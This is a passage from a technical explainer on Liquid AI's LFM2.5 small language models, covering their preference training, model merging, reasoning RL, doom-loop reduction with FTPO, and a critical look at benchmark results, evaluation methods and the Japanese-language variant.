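Δ    = r(chosen)/length(chosen) − r(rejected)/length(rejected)
loss = −ln σ(Δ − m)
```

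Liquid AI set β to 5. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and m is an optional margin by which the chosen response's score must exceed the rejected one's. Lengths are in tokens.

Standard DPO does not divide by length, so long responses can dominate just because they contain more tokens. Suppose the logarithm is 10 for a chosen response of 100 tokens and 20 for a rejected response of 400 tokens. In total, the model has shifted more towards the rejected response. Dividing by length gives a shift per token of 0.1 for the chosen response and 0.05 for the rejected one, so Δ is 5 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 0.25 in favour of the chosen response.

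Comparing two responses during training can make both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The technical report therefore describes an optional second term that scores each response separately and can help keep their probabilities from shifting. It gives several example combinations of the terms but does not specify which were used to train the released models.

### Merging models

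The last stage of LFM2's training was model merging, which combines the parameters of several fine-tuned versions into one model without further training. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.70 in a version good at mathematics and 0.46 in a version good at chat. The techniques Liquid AI tested would treat it differently:

| Technique | Method | Merged value |
|---|---|---|
| Model soup | Average the versions | 0.58 |
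| Task arithmetic | Add both changes to the base | 0.66 |
| TIES | Discard small changes, then any that go against the overall direction | 0.70 |
| DARE | Discard changes at random and enlarge the rest to compensate | 0.90 if half drop out and only the mathematics change survives |
| DELLA | As DARE, but small changes are more likely to go | Depends on chance |

These values use equal weights for model soup and full weight for each change in the other techniques. A single parameter can end up far from its value in either version, as with DARE, but the random errors largely cancel out across a billion parameters.

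Merging models takes little compute, so Liquid AI tried several techniques in parallel and kept the models that scored best in its own tests, which included selected public benchmarks. Picking a model by its benchmark scores tends to inflate those scores. If the published results use the same questions, they may overstate how well the models do on new ones.

### How the Thinking model learned to reason

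Liquid AI announced the reasoning model in *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* on January 20, 2026. The model writes a reasoning trace before its final answer, which lets it work through a problem in several steps. This is meant to make up for some of the knowledge a small model lacks. Liquid AI recommends the reasoning model for tool use and mathematics, and the ordinary Instruct model for chat and creative writing.

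Liquid AI introduced reasoning traces during mid-training because an earlier experiment with a 1B mathematics model had shown that this helped the model learn to reason before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic traces then made this behavior reliable, so the later reinforcement learning didn't need a separate reward for using the right format.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, a program assigns the score using fixed rules. For open-ended tasks, Liquid AI used other language models as judges.

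Its method resembles GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and the two correct ones score 1 and the others 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.25 gives each correct attempt an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. This comparison replaces the critic, a second network that other methods train to estimate how well an attempt should do.

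If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so Liquid AI filtered out these groups. It also omitted two common parts of GRPO, the division of advantages by their spread and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. It limited how far one update could change a token's probability, with different limits for increases and decreases. Distillation from models with other vocabularies brought no significant benefit in preliminary tests.

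Liquid AI began with reinforcement learning on instruction following, then branched out into separate checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, for reasoning, mathematics and tool use. It sometimes merged these branches. After training on tool use, for example, it merged the result with an earlier mathematics checkpoint to recover any mathematical ability the model had lost.

The released model is a merge with 25 different checkpoints in its family tree. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* describes them as 25 specialised versions, but some could be shared ancestors or intermediate merges. Liquid AI doesn't describe its merging method, as the article notes.

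Liquid AI argues that training all the skills together makes them interfere with one another and makes setbacks hard to trace. Separate branches also let small teams work without waiting for each other. The practical advantages are plausible, but the announcement doesn't compare the resulting model with one trained on all the skills at once.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the stages before it, because a model that never succeeds at a task gives it nothing to reinforce. If a small model makes no progress on a task, Labonne recommends adding similar examples to the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning again and then retrying reinforcement learning.

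### Doom loops

Reasoning models sometimes get stuck repeating the same passage until they run out of context, which Liquid AI calls a doom loop. The loop typically starts with a phrase such as "Wait, let me reconsider". At the Samsung phone's 70 tokens per second, filling the context would take nearly eight minutes and produce no answer.

Repetition had become less severe as models grew and their training data improved. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, link its return to the reasoning traces used to train reasoning models, which contain a lot of backtracking and reflection that can easily turn into loops. Several of the instruction-tuned models they tested looped very little.

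A loop also strengthens itself, because each repetition makes the next more likely. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that models start repeating ideas before they repeat the same words. Once the wording repeats too, the model's attention to recent tokens keeps the loop going. Low sampling temperatures make this worse. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the model always chooses the most likely token, so it has no chance of leaving the loop.

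Liquid AI tried to reduce looping in two stages of the Thinking model's training. For preference training, it generated six responses to each prompt, five with random sampling and one with greedy decoding, which was more likely to loop. A language model scored the responses, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response. The rejected response was one that looped, whatever its score, or the lowest-scoring one if none looped. Early in reinforcement learning, Liquid AI also penalised repeated n-grams (sequences of n tokens).

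Liquid AI measured how often the model looped after each stage:

| After this stage | Doom-loop rate |
|---|---|
| Mid-training | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

Fine-tuning barely reduced looping, although its examples contained no loops, because imitating good answers doesn't teach a model what to do once it has started to repeat itself. Distillation can resemble fine-tuning, so Labonne doubts that distilling from a larger model that never loops would be enough. Preference training, which used the model's own loops as bad examples, removed 71% of the loops that remained after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning removed 92% of the rest.

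The final rate is hard to interpret because Liquid AI describes the test only as "a dataset of representative prompts." Labonne said it consisted of difficult tasks from several benchmarks. Neither source gives the number of prompts, the sampling temperature, the length limit or the definition of a loop, any of which could change the rate considerably. If the test counted loops in the same way as the training penalty, the model might have learned to avoid that kind of repetition while still repeating itself in other ways. The table is better evidence of which stages helped than of how often users will see a loop.

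It also can't show how much the n-gram penalty contributed. Reinforcement learning might have reduced looping without the penalty, because an endless loop never reaches an answer and so earns no reward for correctness. But Liquid AI also used overlong-sample masking, which normally excludes attempts that hit the length limit from training. That would exclude many doom loops, and the announcement doesn't explain how the penalty and the masking worked together.

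Liquid AI still recommends running the Thinking model with a repetition penalty of 1.05, which makes tokens slightly less likely once they have appeared. It also recommends a temperature of 0.05, close to greedy decoding, where loops are most likely. In tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) found that a repetition penalty lowered scores on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, because it discouraged phrases the model needed to structure its reasoning. A penalty of 1.05 is mild, but Liquid AI doesn't say how often the model loops without it.

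### Antidoom

In July 2026, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* presented a more targeted remedy, Antidoom, which changes the model's preferences only at the point where a loop begins. Samuel Paech, who wrote the post, had developed the underlying method for a different kind of repetition. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) used it to remove stock phrases from AI-written fiction, such as the name "Elara", which one model used about 85,000 times as often as human writers do.

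Antidoom first runs the model at low temperature on prompts that tend to cause loops. A program looks for any passage that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters, and finds the first token of the first repeat. That token becomes the rejected one, and up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's most likely tokens at that position become the chosen ones. In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, the most common rejected tokens were "the" (11.4%), "So" (4.5%), "Alternatively" (3.2%), "Wait" (2.6%) and "But" (2.5%).

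These words are often useful. "Wait", for example, can introduce a real correction. Suppressing them too strongly makes reasoning worse, so Liquid AI balances the training set to keep a few words from dominating it.

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) then trains the model on that one position. It works with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

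```
loss = preference + λ1 · target + λ2 · rest

preference = weighted average of softplus((m − Δ)/τ) over the chosen tokens
             Δ = logit of the chosen token − logit of the rejected token
             weight = (m − Δ)/m, kept between 0 and 1
target     = average of max(|change in logit| − allowance, 0)²
             over the chosen and rejected tokens
rest       = average of (change in logit)² over all other tokens
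```

Softplus is a smooth function that is close to zero for negative inputs and rises steadily for positive ones. The preference part raises the logits of the chosen tokens until they lead the rejected token's by a margin, m. Suppose m is 2, the logit of the rejected token "Wait" is 6 and that of the chosen token "Therefore" is 5. "Therefore" then trails by 1, so Δ is −1, the weight is 1 and training pushes at full strength. Once "Therefore" leads by 1, the weight falls to 0.5. The push stops at a lead of 2, when "Therefore" is about seven times as likely as "Wait".

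The other two parts limit unwanted changes to the model. The scores of the chosen and rejected tokens can change freely within a small allowance, while any change to the rest of the vocabulary adds to the loss. DPO can also train on a single token, but it raises only one alternative per example and doesn't stop once that alternative leads the rejected token by a set margin.

Paech and colleagues tested these safeguards on Gemma 3 12B, which scored 67.8 for writing quality before training. After FTPO with its normal settings, the score was 67.9. With the margin effectively disabled, it fell to 19.6 and the model began repeating single words, the kind of failure Antidoom is meant to prevent. They also found that FTPO removed 83% to 92% of the unwanted phrases with almost no loss of writing quality, while DPO removed 80% to 82% and lowered the score by 5 to 13 points.

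Liquid AI reports that Antidoom reduced looping on hard mathematics and programming prompts from 10.2% to 1.4% in the early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to about 1% in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. The LFM2.5 model's benchmark scores also rose, which Liquid AI attributes to the reduction in looping. These rates aren't comparable with the Thinking model's 0.36%, because the models and prompts were different. This time, Liquid AI released its code and training prompts and stated what counts as a loop, so others can check the method.

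FTPO can still have side effects. In the *Antislop* tests, one version of Gemma lost about three percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B tended to become repetitive in long stories, so the researchers had to limit training to its output layer. With that limit, FTPO removed only 66% of the unwanted phrases.

Stopping a verbatim loop also doesn't fix its cause, such as the model not knowing a fact it needs. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) tested another remedy, small edits inside the model. In models of 26 and 31 billion parameters, the edits reduced exact repetition on difficult factual questions, but the models often corrected themselves endlessly in new words instead. Antidoom's detector looks for repeated text, so it would miss a model that rephrases the same idea every time.

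Another team has since used FTPO with similar results. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-focused models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, describes a short round of FTPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The FTPO round reduced the average loop rate from 13.8% to 1.2%. The Jais team attributes the loops to fine-tuning, whereas the Thinking model was already looping at about the same rate before its fine-tuning.

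## How well do the text models perform?

Liquid AI calls the Instruct model's results "best-in-class" in four areas, but its own tables clearly support the claim only for instruction following. The model leads narrowly in knowledge, has mixed results in mathematics, and ranks third of six in tool use. The Thinking model is much better at mathematics and somewhat better at tool use, but no better at recalling facts.

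### What the benchmarks test

| Benchmark | Task | Size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions with four options | 198 questions |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions in 14 subjects, most with ten options | About 12,000 questions |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count | About 540 prompts |
| IFBench | The same, with less familiar kinds of instruction | About 300 prompts |
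| Multi-IF | The same over three turns of conversation, in eight languages | About 4,500 conversations |
| GSM8K | School-level word problems | About 1,300 problems |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 problems |
| AIME25 | A harder 2025 competition for US high-school students | 30 problems |
| BFCLv3 | Choosing functions from a list and calling them correctly | Several thousand cases |

Guessing alone scores 25% on GPQA and a little over 10% on MMLU-Pro.

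IFEval can be scored by prompt or by instruction. If a prompt contains three instructions and the model follows two, it scores 0 by prompt and 67% by instruction. Each score has a strict version and a loose one, which ignores extras such as an introductory line. Liquid AI reports the average of all four, which is higher than the strict by-prompt score that some other developers publish.

BFCL stands for Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In an example from Liquid AI's documentation, the model has a function for looking up job applicants and a user asks about candidate 12345. The correct response is `get_candidate_status(candidate_id="12345")`. The benchmark also has tasks that need several calls over a conversation.

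### Instruct against its rivals

The launch table left out GSM8K and MATH-500. Liquid AI added them two weeks later, when it released the Thinking model:

| Benchmark | LFM2.5 Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B | Granite 4.0 1B | Granite 4.0 H 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 38.89 | 34.85 | 24.24 | 24.34 | 24.24 | 16.57 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.35 | 42.91 | 33.53 | 27.64 | 14.04 | 20.80 |
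| IFEval | 86.23 | 73.68 | 79.61 | 80.08 | 63.25 | 52.37 |
| IFBench | 47.33 | 21.33 | 21.00 | 24.93 | 20.47 | 15.93 |
| Multi-IF | 60.98 | 56.48 | 43.65 | 47.56 | 44.31 | 30.16 |
| GSM8K | 64.52 | 33.66 | 73.42 | 69.60 | 42.15 | 39.04 |
| MATH-500 | 63.20 | 70.40 | 44.80 | 47.20 | 45.20 | 23.40 |
| AIME25 | 14.00 | 9.33 | 3.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| BFCLv3 | 49.12 | 46.30 | 52.43 | 50.69 | 16.64 | 21.44 |

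Qwen3-1.7B can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and these scores are without one.

Instruct's best result is on IFBench, where it scores nearly twice as high as the next-best model. Its predecessor, LFM2-1.2B, scored 20.70 there in the *LFM2 Technical Report*, about the same as the rivals. The architecture didn't change between the two, so the improvement must come from training. Instructions that a program can check are convenient for both testing and reinforcement learning, so the model may have improved more on these than on vaguer ones, such as a request for a gentler tone.

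In mathematics, the launch claim relied on AIME25 alone. Instruct scored 14%, which means it solved an average of 4.2 of the 30 problems, compared with 2.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. Liquid AI later added results for GSM8K, where Instruct scored lower than both Granite models, and MATH-500, where it scored lower than Qwen3-1.7B.

The tool-use claim conflicts with the table published alongside it. Both Granite models score higher on BFCLv3 (52.43 and 50.69) than Instruct (49.12).

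### How big does a lead have to be?

Instruct's 38.89% on GPQA Diamond is equivalent to 77 right answers out of 198, and Qwen3-1.7B's 34.85% to 69. A different set of 198 questions of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error estimates how much:

```
standard error of a score = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Instruct:    √(0.3889 × 0.6111 / 198) = 3.46 points
Qwen3-1.7B:  √(0.3485 × 0.6515 / 198) = 3.39 points
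Difference:  √(3.46² + 3.39²)         = 4.84 points
```

Instruct leads by 4.04 points, less than one standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 points behind to 13.5 ahead. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 40% of the time.

This calculation treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. A paired test, which uses only the questions that exactly one model got right, can detect smaller differences. With a margin of eight answers, the difference would be significant on that test only if there were 12 or fewer such questions. Two unrelated models with these scores would have about 92.

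Some of the GPQA scores, such as 24.34%, don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 198 questions, so Liquid AI probably averaged several runs. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from using so few questions.

MMLU-Pro has about 60 times as many questions, so Instruct's lead of 1.4 points over Qwen3-1.7B, though small, is slightly more than twice the standard error and probably real. The 22-point gap on IFBench is far too large to be due to chance.

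### What does reasoning add?

For the Thinking model, Liquid AI's main comparison is with Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode. It ran each model five times and gave the standard deviation:

| Benchmark | LFM2.5 Thinking | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 37.86 ± 0.83 | 36.93 ± 2.07 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.65 ± 0.18 | 56.68 ± 1.29 |
| IFEval | 88.42 ± 0.35 | 71.65 ± 0.13 |
| IFBench | 44.85 ± 0.73 | 25.88 ± 0.30 |
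| Multi-IF | 69.33 ± 0.09 | 60.33 ± 0.02 |
| GSM8K | 85.60 ± 0.00 | 85.60 ± 1.13 |
| MATH-500 | 87.96 ± 0.72 | 81.92 ± 2.99 |
| AIME25 | 31.73 ± 1.81 | 36.27 ± 1.24 |
| BFCLv3 | 56.97 ± 0.30 | 55.41 ± 0.04 |

Liquid AI correctly says that its model matches or exceeds Qwen3-1.7B on most reasoning benchmarks. It also says the model has 40% fewer parameters, but 1.17 billion is only about 31% less than 1.7 billion.

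The Thinking model trails on MMLU-Pro and AIME25. The seven-point gap on MMLU-Pro is much too large to be sampling error. The AIME25 gap is about 1.4 problems out of 30, so it is as uncertain as Instruct's lead on GPQA. The standard deviations in the table don't reflect this uncertainty, because they measure only how much the score varied when the model answered the same questions again. The deviation of 0.00 on GSM8K is odd, since five runs with random sampling on 1,300 problems would normally differ by at least a few answers.

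The Thinking model scores 25 points higher than Instruct on MATH-500, 21 on GSM8K, 18 on AIME25 and eight on BFCLv3, but slightly lower on GPQA and IFBench. Its reasoning also delays the answer, by about 14 seconds for a 1,000-token trace at the Samsung phone's 70 tokens per second. Liquid AI says the Thinking model needs fewer tokens than Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode.

### Same models, different scores

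Liquid AI tested three of the rivals for the *LFM2 Technical Report* in December 2025 and published new scores for them in January 2026. The models were the same, but some of their scores changed a great deal:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51.40 → 33.66 | 59.59 → 42.15 | 35.71 → 39.04 |
| GPQA Diamond | 27.72 → 34.85 | 21.07 → 24.24 | 28.84 → 16.57 |
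| MATH-500 | 70.00 → 70.40 | 43.40 → 45.20 | 25.00 → 23.40 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.04 → 42.91 | 13.72 → 14.04 | 19.37 → 20.80 |
| IFEval | 73.98 → 73.68 | 62.90 → 63.25 | 52.39 → 52.37 |
| IFBench | 21.27 → 21.33 | 17.72 → 20.47 | 16.86 → 15.93 |

Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3 1B each scored over 17 points lower on GSM8K in January than in December, which makes Instruct's lead look much larger. Instruct is 22 points ahead of Gemma's January score but only five ahead of its December score.

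Qwen3-1.7B's January score also seems too low to reflect its ability, since a model that solves 70% of competition problems should solve more than 34% of school-level ones. In December, Liquid AI accepted any response containing the correct number, because Gemma did badly under strict matching. The company doesn't say which method it used in January. A switch to strict matching would explain the two large drops, but not Llama's small rise.

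Llama's January score on GPQA is well below the 25% it could get by guessing. The most likely reason is that many of its responses contained no answer that the scoring program recognised.

The instruction-following scores hardly changed, so the area where LFM2.5 has its largest lead is also the one where the measurements are most consistent.

### Custom parsers and handlers

Small models often work out the right answer but don't write it in the format a scoring program requires. For the LFM2 tests, Liquid AI wrote its own parser to find the answer in each response. On a multiple-choice question, the parser first looks for a letter at the start of one of the last five lines, then for phrases such as "answer is (C)", and eventually accepts any letter followed by punctuation. On GSM8K, it looks for a boxed number and, if nothing else works, takes a number from the end of the text.

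In January, Liquid AI ran GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFBench and AIME25 using the methods of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. For BFCLv3 it used a custom handler, which translates the model's tool calls for the benchmark. LFM2.5 normally writes these calls as Python-style code between two special markers, while many programs expect JSON, a standard data format. Without a suitable handler, the benchmark would mark correct calls as wrong.

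Both tools are reasonable to use. A developer who knows how a model formats its answers can write a similar parser, so a strict test could underestimate how useful the model would be in an app. Liquid AI also adapted its parser to the way rival models format their answers, and gave Gemma and Llama an extra instruction on GSM8K to help them.

But Liquid AI knows best how its own model tends to respond, and its test software is internal, so outsiders can't check whether it treats every model equally. Loose matching can also accept wrong answers, such as 120 when the correct number is 12, because 120 contains 12. And an app that expects a strict format will fail on responses that only a lenient parser can read. On BFCLv3, though, Instruct came third even with Liquid AI's own handler.

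In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) measured how much a lenient parser can change the result. They tested five older models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 100 prompts that named a tool and every value to pass to it, and asked for only a JSON object. They ran each model with and without random sampling, for 1,000 responses in all. Only five responses were valid JSON as written. After a parser removed the surrounding text, the best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right 79% of the time.

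Without random sampling, the same model got every calculation, email and to-do request right, but it got all 20 weather requests wrong because of formatting. The study didn't include LFM2.5. Most of the models in it were base models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so the effect on LFM2.5 is probably smaller.

### Independent tests

Artificial Analysis has tested both LFM2.5 text models. LLMBase's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct*, which republishes the results, gives Instruct 32.6% on GPQA and 43.8% on IFBench, and LLMBase gives the Thinking model 33.9% and 41.8%. These scores are three to six points lower than Liquid AI's, although Liquid AI says it used the same methods as Artificial Analysis. LLMBase may have copied some results incorrectly, since another of its entries lists the Thinking model's figures under Instruct. Still, 43.8% on IFBench is well above anything Liquid AI measured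 for the rivals, so Instruct's lead in instruction following doesn't depend on Liquid AI's own testing.

The models do much worse as agents. On τ²-bench, where a model acts as a customer-service agent and has to resolve a simulated user's problem with tools, Instruct succeeded 10.8% of the time and Thinking 19.6%. Both scored zero on the hard tasks of Terminal-Bench, which involve working on a computer through typed commands. Errors accumulate over a task, so even a model that gets each tool call right 80% of the time will complete a task of five calls without a mistake only about 33% of the time. Liquid AI markets these models as components for agents, and the results suggest that those agents should be given short tasks.

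Both models also scored zero on a test of reasoning over long documents, but its inputs are about 100,000 tokens long, roughly three times the models' limit.

*Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports that the Thinking model matched Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode on Artificial Analysis's overall index. LLMBase lists scores of 8.1 for Thinking and 8.0 for Instruct, so reasoning made almost no difference to the total. These scores can't be compared with those on the current version of the index, which consists largely of long professional, coding and scientific tasks.

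*How Small Can 6G Reason?* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) tested Instruct and nine other models on managing future mobile networks. The models answered 3,722 multiple-choice questions about decisions such as how to divide a network's capacity. Accuracy ranged from 22% for a model with 135 million parameters to 71% for one with 7 billion. Llama 3.2 1B reached 37% and Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 53%, so small differences in size or training matter a lot in this range. Instruct came third on a score that divides accuracy by response time and memory use. That is a good result for a phone or a network device, but the score favors small, fast models and doesn't show that Instruct was more accurate than the larger ones.

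### Facts and hallucinations

The LFM2.5 models are poor at recalling facts, and when they can't recall one, they usually give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions without answer options. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a declined question counts as zero.

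| Model | AA-Omniscience score | Right answers, at most | Wrong answers, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 Instruct | −75 | 12.5% | 75% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | −78 | 11% | 78% |
| LFM2.5 Thinking | −83 | 8.5% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | −66 | 17% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking mode | −23 | 38.5% | 23% |

The last two columns follow from the score. If the Thinking model answered every question, it must have got 8.5% right and 91.5% wrong to score −83. If it declined to answer some, it got less than 8.5% right. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score zero, which is higher than all five models' scores.

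Reinforcement learning may be part of the reason the Thinking model scores lower than Instruct. If a right answer gets 1 and anything else gets 0, a wrong guess scores the same as declining to answer, so training encourages the model to guess. Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never stored, but that doesn't explain the lower score.

These results are consistent with Instruct's lead on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Both benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model can recognise the correct answer or rule out the others, which it can't do when a user asks an open question.

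On Hugging Face, Liquid AI advises against using the Thinking model for "knowledge-intensive tasks and programming," and it gives the same advice for Instruct. It recommends both models for agents, data extraction and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an app finds relevant documents and the model answers from them. Extraction and RAG suit LFM2.5's strengths because the text supplies the facts and the model mainly has to follow instructions.

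Liquid AI advises against using the models for programming, but its announcement of the Thinking model lists programming among the tasks at which the model "shines." Independent results support the warning, with Thinking scoring 4.2% and Instruct 2.3% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

### Compared with the small models of late 2026

Several of the competing models in the January tables were already old. Meta released Llama 3.2 1B in September 2024, and Gemma 3 and Qwen3 came out in spring 2025. Newer small models have appeared since.

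*MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them at Meta under a single protocol. It didn't include LFM2.5, so the table below combines Liquid AI's scores for the Thinking model with Meta's scores for the others. Differences of a few points mean little here.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 Thinking | 1.17 billion | 85.6 | 88.0 | 31.7 |
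| MobileLLM-R1.5 | 0.95 billion | 83.7 | 86.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2.27 billion | 76.2 | 67.8 | 16.5 |
| MobileLLM-R2 | 2.50 billion | 91.9 | 91.0 | 49.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3.08 billion | 88.0 | 91.8 | 37.7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.12 billion, 2 billion effective | 90.1 | 77.4 | 36.0 |

The Thinking model still does well in mathematics for its size. MobileLLM-R1.5 matches it with fewer parameters, but it is a specialist and scores only 10.2% on a newer version of BFCL. Qwen3.5-2B's scores are lower than those Liquid AI measured for the older Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, so the two companies probably used different reasoning settings.

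The greatest progress has been in programming. MobileLLM-R2 fixed 30.9% of the real software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, while Gemma 4 E2B fixed 1.1% and SmolLM3-3B fixed none. MobileLLM-R2 has about twice as many parameters as LFM2.5's 1.2B models, but it was pretrained on only 1.2 trillion tokens, compared with their 28 trillion. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result largely to choosing pretraining data with agents in mind. They also trained the model to imitate a much larger one. This suggests that a small model's weakness at programming depends on its training as well as its size.

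LFM2.5 has a direct competitor of similar size in MiniCPM5. *MiniCPM5 1B* reports that its model leads a group of small open models that includes LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, especially in tool use. The model can also take in four times as much text at once as LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking. *MiniCPM5 2B* makes a similar claim against the later LFM2.5-2.6B. MiniCPM5's developers chose which rivals to include, as Liquid AI did in January.

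## What does the Japanese model add?

LFM2.5-1.2B-JP follows Japanese instructions much better than the general Instruct model but has only slightly more knowledge. Both models have the same architecture and size, so the difference comes from training.

### Why specialise?

The general models use 1.17 billion parameters for eight languages, and most of LFM2's training text was in English. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report*, 20% of its pretraining text was in nine other languages. Japanese was one of six priority languages, but an equal split among the nine would have given it about 2% of all the text. The non-English fine-tuning examples were split equally among seven languages, so about 154,000 of the 5.39 million total examples were in Japanese. Liquid AI hasn't disclosed the proportions for LFM2.5.

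The best evidence that specialising helps at this size comes from Shisa.AI, which develops Japanese-English models. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) uses a language model to compare each candidate's translations with those of 20 fixed reference models, then converts the results to a 0-to-10 scale. For translation into Japanese, LFM2-1.2B scored 1.63 and Shisa's Japanese fine-tune of it scored 5.75. On this scale, the fine-tune would win about seven in eight direct comparisons with the original. It also beat LFM2-2.6B, which is more than twice its size and scored just over 5. However, Shisa made both the test and the fine-tune, and it uses the test while developing its models.

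Evidence from larger models is less clear. *Adapting Methods for Domain-Specific Japanese Small LMs* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 technical questions in Japanese. The Japanese-adapted Swallow-8B got full marks on 84%, while the multilingual Qwen2.5-7B did so on 49%. The paper suggests that multilingual pretraining dilutes Japanese technical vocabulary, but Swallow is built on Meta's Llama, so the two models differ in more than their mix of training languages.

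Liquid AI has said little about how it turned the Base model into a Japanese one. Its documentation mentions only "specialized Japanese training data." It doesn't give the amount or the sources, or say whether the model had more pretraining or only fine-tuning.

### The January scores

| Model | M-IFEval (instructions) | GSM8K (mathematics) | JMMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 JP | 58.1 | 56.0 | 50.7 |
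| LFM2.5 Instruct | 41.8 | 46.8 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, without reasoning | 40.3 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| TinySwallow-1.5B | 36.6 | 47.2 | 48.0 |
| Sarashina2.2-1B | 21.9 | 44.4 | 40.2 |

All three tests are in Japanese, and Liquid AI ran them itself. Specialising in Japanese does not by itself guarantee better scores. Sakana AI's Japanese model, TinySwallow, does about as well as the multilingual Qwen3 in knowledge and mathematics but worse at following instructions. SB Intuitions' Japanese model, Sarashina, scores below Instruct on every test.

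The JP model leads Instruct by 16.3 points in instruction following, 9.2 in mathematics and 3.0 in knowledge. The lead in mathematics is the least certain. Every GSM8K score in the table is a multiple of 0.4, which fits a test of 250 problems, of which JP solved 140 and Instruct 117. The gap is about twice its standard error. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-JP-202606*, the page for a later Japanese model, lists Instruct's score as 50.2 instead of 46.8, which would reduce the lead to 5.8 points, and a lead that small could be due to chance. The lead in instruction following is about three standard errors, although M-IFEval has only 172 Japanese prompts.

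Instruct had more to gain in instruction following because it was unusually bad at it in Japanese. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models of the time, which scored 11 to 20 points lower in Japanese than on the English IFEval. Instruct scores 86.2 on IFEval and 41.8 in Japanese, a drop of 44 points, even though Liquid AI used the more lenient "loose" scoring for the Japanese test. The model had apparently learned to follow instructions but often failed to do so in Japanese, a problem that fine-tuning can fix. Fine-tuning is less suited to adding knowledge, because the model must fit each new fact into the same limited number of parameters.

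### What the tests leave out

Like IFEval, M-IFEval checks only rules that a program can verify. Some are specific to Japanese, such as a ban on katakana, the script used mainly for foreign loanwords. The eight models followed this rule only 14.3% of the time on average. The test does not measure whether an answer is true, natural or polite.

Japanese expresses politeness through verbs, which change with the relationship between speaker and listener. "Eat" is *taberu* among friends, *tabemasu* in polite conversation and *meshiagarimasu* when speaking respectfully of what a customer does. English has no equivalent, and Lin and Lensenmayer note that systems translating into Japanese often choose the wrong level of formality. A shop assistant app could get full marks on M-IFEval even if it addressed customers as close friends.

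JMMLU consists mostly of multiple-choice questions translated from the American MMLU, with a smaller number about Japan. The GSM8K questions are American word problems translated into Japanese, and answers are graded only on the final number. Liquid AI recommends the JP model for applications "where cultural and linguistic nuance matter," but none of the three tests measures nuance. The company also lists translation as a use but hasn't published a translation score.

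### The June 2026 model

On June 5, 2026, Liquid AI and its Japanese subsidiary released a successor, LFM2.5-1.2B-JP-202606. It was trained on 31.5 trillion tokens, 3.5 trillion more than the Base model, and officially supports only English and Japanese. The companies also released LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B-JP, Liquid AI's first audio model for Japanese.

This time Liquid AI tested more skills, all in Japanese:

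| Benchmark | June JP | January JP | Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B | Granite 4.0 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JMMLU | 54.19 | 50.7 | 47.61 | 47.67 | 33.93 |
| JCulture | 35.77 | – | 28.42 | 33.33 | 34.38 |
| GPQA | 28.69 | – | 31.72 | 26.26 | 24.44 |
| M-IFEval | 79.08 | 58.1 | 40.44 | 40.29 | 27.56 |
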